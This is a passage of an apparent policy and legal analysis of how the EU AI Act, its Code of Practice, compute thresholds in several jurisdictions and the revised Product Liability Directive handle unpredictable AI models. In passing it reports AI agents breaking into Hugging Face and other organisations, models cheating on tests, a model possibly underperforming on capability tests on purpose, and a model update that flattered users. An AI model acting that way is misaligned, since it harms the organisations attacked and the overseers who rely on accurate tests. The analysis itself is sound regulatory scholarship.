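Many providers keep their training compute secret, so the guidelines set fallback limits. If a firm can't find out or estimate the compute used to train a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, the amount the Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

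The test spares small firms much paperwork, and even a firm that exceeds the limit should only have to document its changes. But compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. In Hawkins and colleagues' experiment, 1,000 harmless questions and answers, the same number as in the example above, were enough to make one small model much more willing to comply with harmful requests.

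A firm that caused such a change by accident would be far below the limit. The original provider would not have made the change and might not know about it. If the chatbot isn't high-risk, nobody may have a clear duty under the Act to test the fine-tuned version. A rule based on whether the firm had repeated the provider's safety tests after training would do more for safety, but those tests would cost the firm more than a calculation does.

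### How the firm can complain

A firm that thinks a model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55 can report the provider to the AI Office, whereas in 2023 it could only have tried to bargain with a company that sold its model "as is". The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires the firm to explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, give reasons for its complaint and include enough information for officials to assess it.

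A six-person firm may still hesitate to accuse the company that supplies the most important part of its only product. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that complaints can't be anonymous, that the Commission keeps personal data from them for ten years after closing the case, and that the model's provider can see the file to defend itself.

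A complaint also has to be about a breach of the provider's duties. The firm could report that a provider refused to explain its model's limitations, but a wrong answer about food assistance is not in itself a breach, and the procedure doesn't award compensation.

The claimant has even less access to the model's provider. The European Commission's public *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. If she thinks the chatbot itself breaks the law, she can complain to a national authority, which can ask the AI Office for help if it needs information about the underlying model.

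### What the Code of Practice requires for unforeseen risks

Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks but gives little detail about how. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with about 1,000 interested parties. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. A provider that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that it complies in some other way.

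Unpredictability matters much more in the Code's safety and security chapter than in the Act. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and several of its measures allow for the possibility that a company's expectations may be wrong.

Each company defines levels of risk for its models, based for instance on what they could help an attacker do. It must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the company must state its assumptions. This kind of capability forecasting will probably work best for abilities that are already improving steadily in smaller models. For an ability that no existing model has, there may be no trend to extrapolate.

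The company also has to run quicker tests at set points during development, such as after a certain amount of training compute. If the original forecast was wrong and an ability appeared halfway through training, these tests would let the company find it before release.

Evaluations have to include some open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, as well as fixed lists of questions. Open-ended testing makes it more likely that someone will try the kind of exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real organisations, but doesn't guarantee it.

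A company has to decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and then leave a safety margin between that limit and its own estimate of the risk. The margin has to allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, abilities that improve after the assessment, and safeguards that people get around.

The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, but research can suggest one. Most of Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the worst query's risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. A company that relied on a similar forecast and wanted to keep the true risk below 1% should therefore aim for a forecast below 0.1%, although the true risk would still sometimes exceed 1%.

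After releasing a model, companies have to keep looking for signs that it is riskier than they thought. They can collect users' feedback, analyse logs in ways that protect privacy, and watch public forums for new kinds of misuse. They also have to give some independent researchers free access to their models.

**Incident reports.** Under the Code, a company that learns its model was involved in an incident has two days to make a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. If a breach like the one in Australia happened in the EU and were serious enough to count, the AI Office should hear of it within days of the company finding out, but the Code wouldn't require the company to tell the website's owner.

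Under the EU's rules, unpredictability strongly affects what the most advanced providers must do, but has almost no effect on which providers have those duties. A company with a very capable and very predictable model would still need a safety margin, although it could justify a smaller one.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers of general-purpose models have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them for the first year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself or send in independent experts, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

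The enforcement powers took effect just after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post, according to 高's (2026) report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) included AI "acting outside human control" among the risks the rules address.

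On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative, but he thinks the requests show that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

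In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the questions, which the news site Rapporteur first reported. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Almost all of these questions concern how models behave in use, and the companies could answer them without having foreseen the incidents, provided they had learned from them.

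By late November, The Future Society and two other organisations, joined by several researchers and politicians, had written an open letter urging the EU to follow the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves, including how much compute they used, and that the EU needs the means to check those reports.

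Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites an estimate by Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the letter, that the Office will need at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, and that its planned staffing looks inadequate.

The newest prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026 and bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A company breaks it by selling a system for that purpose, or by selling one for other purposes if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company lacks adequate safeguards.

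This is one of the few places where the Act's treatment of a company depends on predictability. The usual argument for regulating large models is that their behavior is hard to predict, but here the company is responsible because it could have predicted the result. An image that nobody could foresee or produce again would not make it responsible. The word "reproducible" could be hard to apply, since the same request can give different results. A system that produced a banned image in one of every twenty attempts would look harmless to most people who tried it once, but anyone could reproduce the image by asking often enough.

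### Carey's objection that the Act makes uncertainty into law

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act tries to control an uncertain technology with an equally uncertain category, "systemic risk". In his account, lawmakers used the term as a stand-in for their own lack of knowledge about what advanced models might do. Companies can tell from the term that they have duties, but not which dangers they should prevent. He borrows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's description of legal formulas that leave every decision open and merely give the impression that something is happening.

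Carey uses an older EU law to show the risk of basing rules on unsettled science. To protect fish stocks, the EU regulated the size of the holes in fishing nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned the policy because catching the biggest fish left fewer of the fish most likely to produce large offspring. Carey fears that rules about AI models will become outdated in the same way, particularly because the law defines the most capable models by comparison with those that already exist.

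The objection is partly right. The definition of systemic risk is so broad that it is hard to tell from the Act alone whether a given model poses such a risk. But Carey goes too far in saying that the compute threshold provides no certainty. A company planning a training run can tell from the threshold whether it will have to notify the Commission, though not which dangers to look for.

Carey worked from the third draft of the Code. The final version always requires companies to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. These risks are concrete enough to test. AISI and Gray Swan, for instance, already test how models behave in cyberattacks or when they can cross a boundary to reach a goal. The category therefore has more content than it did when Carey described it.

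Carey's second complaint is that the Act leaves too much to the companies. They helped draft the Code and carry out most of the assessments themselves. He expects them to concentrate on risks they can measure and neglect others, such as threats to fundamental rights, which the Code's third draft had moved to a list of optional topics. The final Code requires companies to consider fundamental rights but lets them decide whether their model poses a systemic risk to those rights. Each company also sets its own acceptable risk levels and safety margin, so two companies could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

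Some of this is hard to avoid, because a law can't list dangers that nobody has thought of, and the companies know most about their own models. The key question is whether anyone can overrule them. The law allows the Commission to reject a company's assessment, test the model and order changes, but by late November it was publicly known only to have asked questions. If it accepts the answers without checking them, Carey will have been largely right.

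His third complaint is about the gap between how the Act regulates models and how it regulates systems. The provider of a model with systemic risk has extensive duties, but the maker of a product built on that model may have almost none unless the product is high-risk. Yet a model harms people only through the products that contain it. The gap is narrower when one company makes both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, because the AI Office then generally supervises the product as well as the model. It is widest for products like the benefits chatbot, where the maker is too small to investigate the model and the model's provider may know nothing about how the product is used.

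Carey accepts that heavier duties on such firms could overwhelm them, and he doesn't propose a solution. The delay to the high-risk rules widens the gap. Until December 2027, most of the duties meant for a chatbot that assesses people's eligibility for benefits won't apply, even when that use is clear.

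## Compute thresholds: does a number of operations pick out the unpredictable models?

The EU places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Laws in California, New York and South Korea set the threshold ten times higher. None of these thresholds is based on predictability, so they can pick out unpredictable models only if training compute is a good proxy for unpredictability.

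### How to estimate training compute

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token adds up the two parts of a training step. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more. For large models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those active parameters count.

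Take a model with 100 billion parameters. With 15 trillion tokens of training text, it stays under the EU's line:

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 9 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

With 20 trillion tokens, it goes over:

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

A company can also work from its hardware:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{time} \times \text{utilisation}$$

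Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, usually 20% to 60%. An Nvidia H100 chip peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Ten thousand of them at 40% utilisation would train the first version in 26 days and the second in 35. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives a real example from the European Commission, in which a small model took 370,000 hours of H100 time and used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. This implies that the chips ran at about half their peak speed.

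The two methods often disagree. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That is more than the gap between the two versions of the example model. For the 15-trillion-token version, a hardware estimate 1.4 times the other estimate would be 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold. The researchers suggest that companies report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which here would be about 1.07 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold.

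### What changes between 15 and 20 trillion tokens

A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, test the model for systemic risks and report serious incidents, but the model itself hardly changes. In the scaling law for loss, the term for having too few parameters stays the same. If the exponent for text were 0.3, the term for having too little text would fall by about 8%. Under the formula that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, with an exponent of 0.2, a score of 50% would rise to about 52%.

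There is no evidence that the second version would be harder to forecast, make errors that are harder to find, or vary more between runs. The provider's other choices, such as the effort setting that changed how often Gemini 4 Carbon guesses, probably matter much more.

Any cut-off, such as a speed limit, separates some nearly identical cases, so comparing two models just either side of a compute threshold doesn't test it fairly. The threshold can still be useful if models far above it have more of the relevant property than models far below it. Models far above it are broadly more capable, but the evidence on errors, repeated runs and cheating doesn't show that they are less predictable. Outsiders lack the compute figures to settle the question for the newest models, but the Commission can demand those figures and the test results.

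### The thresholds now in law

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Start date | Other conditions | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | 2 August 2025 | None, but the provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk | Capability |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | 1 January 2026 | Fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Capability, and sparing smaller companies |
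| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ | 22 January 2026 | Must also be state of the art and able to cause widespread, serious harm | Potential impact |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | 1 January 2027 | Fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Capability |

California's SB 53 was the first US state law to require standard safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires every developer above the compute threshold to publish a short report on each new model and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise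 the results of their risk assessments.

The short report includes the release date, intended uses and supported languages, but not error rates or consistency. The six-person firm with the benefits chatbot could learn from it that a model supports Spanish, but not how often its Spanish answers are wrong.

New York rewrote its RAISE Act in March 2026 to match most of California's law. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and that firms which only build on other companies' models are exempt. The largest developers will also have to register with the state and help pay for the office that supervises them. The federal government wants to limit state regulation of AI and could challenge both states' laws.

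**South Korea.** The law's safety duties apply only to systems that reach 10²⁶ operations, are state of the art and are capable of widespread harm, as Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The government chose 10²⁶ partly to match the American figure. Developers must manage risks throughout the system's life and report safety incidents within 24 hours. A firm that modifies such a system can take on these duties if its fine-tuning changes the system's risk profile. This test is closer to what matters for safety than the EU's, which measures how much compute the modification used. For now the penalties are light, with a maximum fine of 30 million won and a one-year grace period.

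California's legislators wrote that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", and that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. A California Legislature analysis of the bill includes the argument that companies above the compute threshold spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The New York State Senate's text includes the same concern about capabilities.

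Both states' laws address unpredictability only indirectly. They say that incident reports will help the government if advanced capabilities "emerge", which suggests that nobody may have forecast them. But they also define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. This definition excludes dangers that nobody could foresee. The duty to report incidents depends less on foresight, because it covers any loss of control that kills or injures someone. It would probably not cover an incident like the breach of the Australian Medicare portal, in which nobody was hurt.

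### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler favour compute mainly because it is practical. A company can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. A company that cuts its compute to avoid regulation will usually get a weaker model, unless it has found a better method. Compute also tracks cost. They estimate that, at 2024 prices, 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a high threshold exempts most universities and start-ups.

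They treat compute as a rough proxy for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If each were 0.8 and compute and risk were connected only through this chain, their correlation would be only about 0.5 (0.8³). They therefore want the threshold to trigger notification and testing, and the choice of expensive safeguards to depend on the test results. US environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before they order a full risk assessment.

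Heim and Koessler make more cautious claims about predictability than many supporters of regulation do. They expect more capable models to do more harm when they fail, but also to be more accurate, more robust and harder to trick. They say there is too little data to tell which effect is larger.

Their best argument from unpredictability is that models larger than any that now exist may have "unprecedented and hard-to-predict dangerous capabilities". Like the Commission's warning about novel risks, this is a reason to monitor the leading developers, but not to keep the same compute threshold for long.

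### What a count of training operations misses

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that the proxy is crude but reply that she overlooks its limited role as a filter. Changes in how companies build models have since strengthened her argument.

More of a model's training now happens after pre-training. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because later stages usually added about 1% to the total. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on those stages. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, now say the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. By default, they would count all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters.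 California and New York also count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.

Counting the later stages solves only part of the problem, since a little extra compute can greatly improve a model's performance. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At those rates, the example model below the EU's threshold could perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although its official total might barely increase.

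A small model can also gain ability from a larger one through *distillation*, in which a company trains it to imitate the larger model's outputs. Under Erben and colleagues' rules, the small model's total can include the operations used to produce those outputs, but not the far greater number used to train the larger model. A company can also have one model write training text for another. Erben and colleagues would leave out the operations used to write that text because they are hard to audit, whereas under the AI Act's recitals they should count. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on such text. The fine-tuning added about 2% to its training compute.

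The thresholds also leave out the compute a model uses when it answers, which a customer can increase by turning up the model's reasoning setting without changing its training compute. This compute may matter more for predictability than training compute does. Hägele and colleagues found that inconsistent errors were much more clearly associated with longer reasoning than with model size, and the OpenAI agents most involved in the Hugging Face attack had used unusually large amounts of reasoning.

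The AI Act originally regulated systems by their use, whatever technology they relied on. CERRE (2025), a European think tank, makes the more legal objection that the compute thresholds depart significantly from that approach. Erben and colleagues still call compute the best available proxy for judging a model before its release.

### Which way the threshold should move

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler could name only a handful of models that had passed, or had probably passed, 10²⁵ FLOP. By April 2026, tens more were about to pass it, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Erben and colleagues had recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

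France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but as of April it had not committed to a change.

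Raising the compute threshold would help only for a limited time. The compute used for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, they would outgrow a tenfold increase in the threshold in 17 to 20 months.

Whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold over time depends on what it is for. To cover every model with a given level of ability, they should lower it, because better methods achieve the same results with less compute. But if they are worried about surprises from the first models of a new size, they should raise it as the leading companies train with more compute.

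One option is to tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of its compute. This fits the worry about surprises best, but a company planning a new model could not be sure where the threshold would be when training ended. Older models would also drop out of the strict tier even if they had dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a browser, which do no less damage when many companies' models have them.

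### When making a model more dependable uses more compute

Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova (2024), in *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI*, argue that a compute threshold can discourage companies from making their models more trustworthy. They want general-purpose models to include an uncertainty estimate with each answer so that people can check the doubtful ones, but good methods for producing these estimates need extra computation.

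The most popular method is an *ensemble*. A company trains the same model $M$ times, typically five, from different random starting points, and compares the answers. If $p_i$ is the probability that copy $i$ gives to an answer, the combined prediction and its uncertainty are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \qquad\qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(p_i - \mu)^2$$

Suppose five copies of the benefits chatbot's model each estimate the chance that a claimant is eligible. If the estimates are 0.80, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.90, the variance is 0.002 and the firm can be fairly comfortable with the combined answer of 0.85. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the combined answer is 0.5 and the variance is 0.092, so a caseworker should take over.

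A provider might train five copies of a model to show its customers which answers to doubt. Training one copy might take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but training all five would take 1.5 × 10²⁵. If all five count toward the threshold, the extra copies would move the provider into the systemic-risk tier.

The dilemma is real in principle, but it probably affects few companies. With an ensemble of five, only a model that starts between 2 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP would cross the threshold, and the fivefold training cost might deter a company before the regulation did. Other methods add little or nothing to training compute. One switches off random parts of a single model and runs it 10 to 50 times per question, so most of the extra compute is used when the model answers. Others add about 10%, which would take the model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP only to 9.9 × 10²⁴. But they rely on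 assumptions that don't suit every kind of model.

Erben and colleagues propose not adding up the compute of separate models in an ensemble, because combining models rarely produces abilities that none of them had. This would remove most of the remaining problem. However, they advise against a general exemption for safety techniques, because these are often hard to tell apart from techniques that make a model more capable, and some do both.

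Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova describe models with high-impact capabilities as characterised by "unpredictability", which is not part of the Act's definition. If the threshold were meant to measure unpredictability, though, their example would be a serious objection to it. Of two equally capable products, the one that took more compute could be the one whose errors are easier to find. (Even that is not guaranteed, as they acknowledge, because a model can be confident and wrong.)

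### Other possible triggers

| Trigger | When a regulator can know it | What it is a guide to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Capability and cost | Misses later improvements and compute used in answering |
| Capability tests | During or after training | What a model can do | Companies can choose or game the tests |
| Number of users | After release | How many people a failure could reach, and how often rare behaviour will appear | Comes too late for testing before release |
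| Company size | At any time | Ability to pay for compliance | Unrelated to how the model behaves |
| Measured reliability | After training | Error location, run-to-run variation or cheating, depending on the test | No agreed measure, and results vary by task |

**Capability tests** measure the danger that most of these laws describe more directly than compute does. A study in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining many benchmarks into a few overall scores to identify the most capable models. This would catch a small model that gained its abilities through distillation. But it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, and Heim and Koessler warn that a company, or a deceptive model, could underperform on the tests on purpose. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in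 the German parliament's lobbying register, proposes capability as only an optional alternative to compute, because models quickly outgrow existing benchmarks.

**The number of users** is most clearly connected to behaviour in use, since rare responses turn up more often when more people ask questions. The EU already places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act also lets the Commission put a model in the stricter tier because of its reach. Heim and Koessler suggest combining the number of users with compute, which would cover widely used models as well as the largest ones.

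**Company size** is easy to check from a company's accounts. New York first defined large developers by compute and then switched to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But a start-up with little revenue could train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have only the lighter duties. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and might then require another law.

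**Measured reliability** is the only option that tests for unpredictability itself. A regulator would have to decide which sense of unpredictability to measure and keep useless models from scoring well, since a model can get a guessing rate of zero by declining every question, or perfect consistency by failing every task.

Reliability would also be a poor trigger for duties about dangerous capabilities. A 10% limit on Gray Swan's cheating test would cover Gemini 3.8 Flash but not GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two most capable models on Epoch AI's index. Such a limit would make sense for a duty to warn customers about cheating, but not for a duty to check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

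## Liability when nobody foresaw the harm

Compute thresholds and reporting duties apply before anyone gets hurt, while liability law determines who pays afterwards. A provider can monitor its model and report incidents without having foreseen them, but whether it must compensate someone for a harm it did not foresee depends on the kind of liability rule.

Under *fault liability*, people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, they pay even if they were careful. Blasting with explosives is a standard example of an activity with strict liability.

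### How foresight affects each rule

A well-known American test of carelessness comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A company is careless if it skips a precaution for which

$$B < p \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $p$ is the probability of harm without it, and $L$ is the size of the loss.

Suppose the six-person firm has adapted its benefits chatbot for a welfare office in an EU country, where it answers 73,000 questions a year. The chatbot wrongly tells a woman she is ineligible for a benefit, so she doesn't apply and loses €1,800. The firm could have paid a caseworker €5,000 a year to check such answers. Skipping the check is careless if one answer in 10,000 causes a loss like hers, since expected losses are then about €13,000 a year, but reasonable if only one in a million does, since they are then about €130.

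Negligence depends on the probability of harm that a careful firm could have estimated beforehand. If neither the firm nor the model's provider had any reason to expect the error, nobody was careless and the woman bears the loss. Under strict liability, she would get her €1,800 even if nobody could have foreseen the error.

Strict liability doesn't always lead to more precautions, since a firm still wouldn't spend €5,000 to avoid €130 in claims. But it gives companies a reason to look for unknown risks, because they will have to pay for the harm those cause too. Fault rules can discourage companies from looking, because a company that finds a risk and doesn't address it may be liable for harm that would otherwise have been excused as unforeseeable.

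### The woman's claim under fault rules

As Fernandez (2023) explains in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, the woman would usually have to prove the damage, somebody's fault and a causal link between the two. Her case depends heavily on how the court describes what went wrong. Everyone in the business knew that the chatbot would get some answers wrong, even though nobody foresaw this particular error. Courts often ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so she could argue that it was careless to publish the chatbot without a caseworker to back it up.

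The firm could reply that it had tested the chatbot thoroughly and warned users to check the answers. A similar defence failed in Germany in June 2026, when a court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the argument that users can check for themselves. But Google made both the model and the product, whereas the provider of the model behind the benefits chatbot could say that it had never heard of the chatbot and had not chosen to run it without a caseworker.

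Some legal systems, including Germany's, also restrict claims for purely financial loss caused by carelessness when the two sides have no contract.

### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985. The revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), explicitly extends it to software, whether the software runs on the user's device or online. The directive treats software developers, including providers of AI systems, as manufacturers. Its rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, also titled *Liability for defective products*. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for national governments to write the rules into their own law. No court has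 therefore applied them yet, and the 1985 rules still govern products already on sale.

The woman's €1,800 is outside the Directive, because purely financial loss doesn't give rise to a claim. Nor do discrimination or breaches of privacy by themselves, so a claimant couldn't use it to sue over a model's racial bias, even though providers can measure bias in advance. The result changes if the chatbot causes a different kind of harm:

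| What happens | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|
| The woman doesn't apply for a benefit and loses €1,800 | No |
| The chatbot wrongly says her prescriptions are no longer free, so she stops taking insulin and ends up in hospital | Injury is covered, and so are the wages she loses because of it, but the firm may argue that the answer was only "information" |
| A version that can act for her deletes her family photos to free up storage | Yes, unless she can restore them at no cost |
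| The same version deletes the welfare office's records | No, because they are professional data |

The insulin case is uncertain because the Directive doesn't count information, such as the content of e-books and media files, as a product. A chatbot is software, but its answers are text, so the woman would argue that the software malfunctioned, and the firm would argue that she relied on bad information. The Directive's wording supports both arguments, so the courts will have to decide. The photo case is less uncertain because the software itself destroyed the photos.

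Only individuals can claim under these rules, so the companies whose systems AI agents broke into in 2026 could not have used them to recover their own losses.

### Unexpected behaviour as a defect

Strict liability under the Directive still requires a defect. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect or as the law requires. In the insulin case, the woman doesn't have to show that anyone was careless, but one wrong answer may not be enough to show that the chatbot was defective.

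Under Article 7, courts must consider whether a product can keep learning or acquire new features after its release. An accompanying recital adds that a company that builds a product that can start behaving in unexpected ways "should remain liable" for any harm that results. This comes close to placing the risk of an unpredictable model on its maker.

However, both passages fit some surprises better than others. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users changes the product, and the manufacturer remains responsible for software updates under its control. But when a user finds a new way to prompt a model whose parameters haven't changed, they discover an ability it already had. A court could still call the behaviour unexpected, but the reference to new features would help the claimant less.

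Warnings do not make a defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The notice "answers may be wrong" under the chatbot would therefore be one factor in judging what users can expect, but it wouldn't be decisive.

### Who pays

If the chatbot is defective because the model inside it is, the woman can claim the full amount from either the firm or the provider. But the provider is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the firm's product or from instructions the firm gave the provider. The provider would presumably argue that the model was adequate for general use and that the mistake was letting it advise people with diabetes about prescriptions without anyone checking the advice. The firm has no equivalent defence, because it is liable for the whole product, including the parts it bought.

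A firm that modifies a product can also be treated as its manufacturer. Where product-safety law sets no other test, this happens if the modification changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and either increases the risk or creates a new hazard. This test could cover fine-tuning on a thousand questions and answers, which would fall below the AI Act's threshold of one-third of the original training compute.

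If the firm builds on a free, open-source model that its developer released outside any commercial activity, the developer is exempt and only the firm is liable.

### How much the woman has to prove

An injured user must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. This could be difficult when a system's answers vary. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in twenty attempts, a single attempt to reproduce it in court would probably fail, which would help the provider.

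The Directive eases the claimant's burden of proof. Once she has made a plausible case, the court can order the firm or the provider to hand over relevant evidence, such as records of the conversation or test results. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. One example in the recitals is a product without the logging that the law requires. The AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems doesn't apply until December 2027, so this route will be of little use to her before then.

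If the case is still too complex for the injured person to prove in the ordinary way, she only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it likely caused her injury. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

### The defence that nobody could have known

Under Article 11, however, a company isn't liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is "the most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible", so the company's own ignorance is not a defence. The relevant period can include the whole time the product is under the manufacturer's control. A provider that still hosts a model three years after its release may therefore have to keep up with three years of new research.

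Does it help or hurt a provider to say that large models are known to be unpredictable? That depends on which kind of unpredictability caused the harm:

- **Known rate, unknown location.** A provider may know from its tests that its model often guesses, without knowing which answers will be wrong. If the defect is the guessing, the provider had already discovered it and the defence should fail.
- **A very rare response.** A failure that occurs once in a million queries is hard to find but not beyond the reach of science. Researchers have published a method for forecasting such failures from small tests. The provider might do better to argue that the public isn't entitled to expect a lower rate, so there is no defect.
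- **A new kind of behaviour.** Before 2025, few people could have known that training a model on insecure code might make it recommend violence. A company that did so in 2024 would have had a reasonable defence. Since researchers published the effect, a company that did the same thing today would have a much weaker one.

The harder question is what counts as the defect. A provider could accept that large models sometimes behave unexpectedly and still use the defence, by arguing that nobody could have discovered the particular behaviour that caused the harm. A claimant would reply that the defect was releasing such a model without adequate safeguards, which anyone could have discovered. The recital about unexpected behaviour favours the claimant. But recitals can't override an article, and if every surprise counted as a known risk, the defence would almost never apply to AI.

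EU member states can also remove the defence by keeping existing laws that do so or, if the public interest justifies it, passing new ones for specific types of product. A provider could therefore be liable for unforeseen harm in one country and not in another.

### What contract terms can exclude

The Directive doesn't let a company limit its liability to an injured person by contract. If the woman in the insulin case is entitled to €30,000, a clause capping the provider's liability at $200 doesn't reduce that amount.

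A company that has paid the whole claim can try to recover money from others who are liable, but national law decides how. The Directive specifically allows a small software company and a manufacturer that uses its software to agree that the manufacturer won't seek repayment from it. It gives large model providers no such protection. Even so, a six-person firm that paid a €30,000 claim might have to fight a long case to find out whether the provider's terms were valid.

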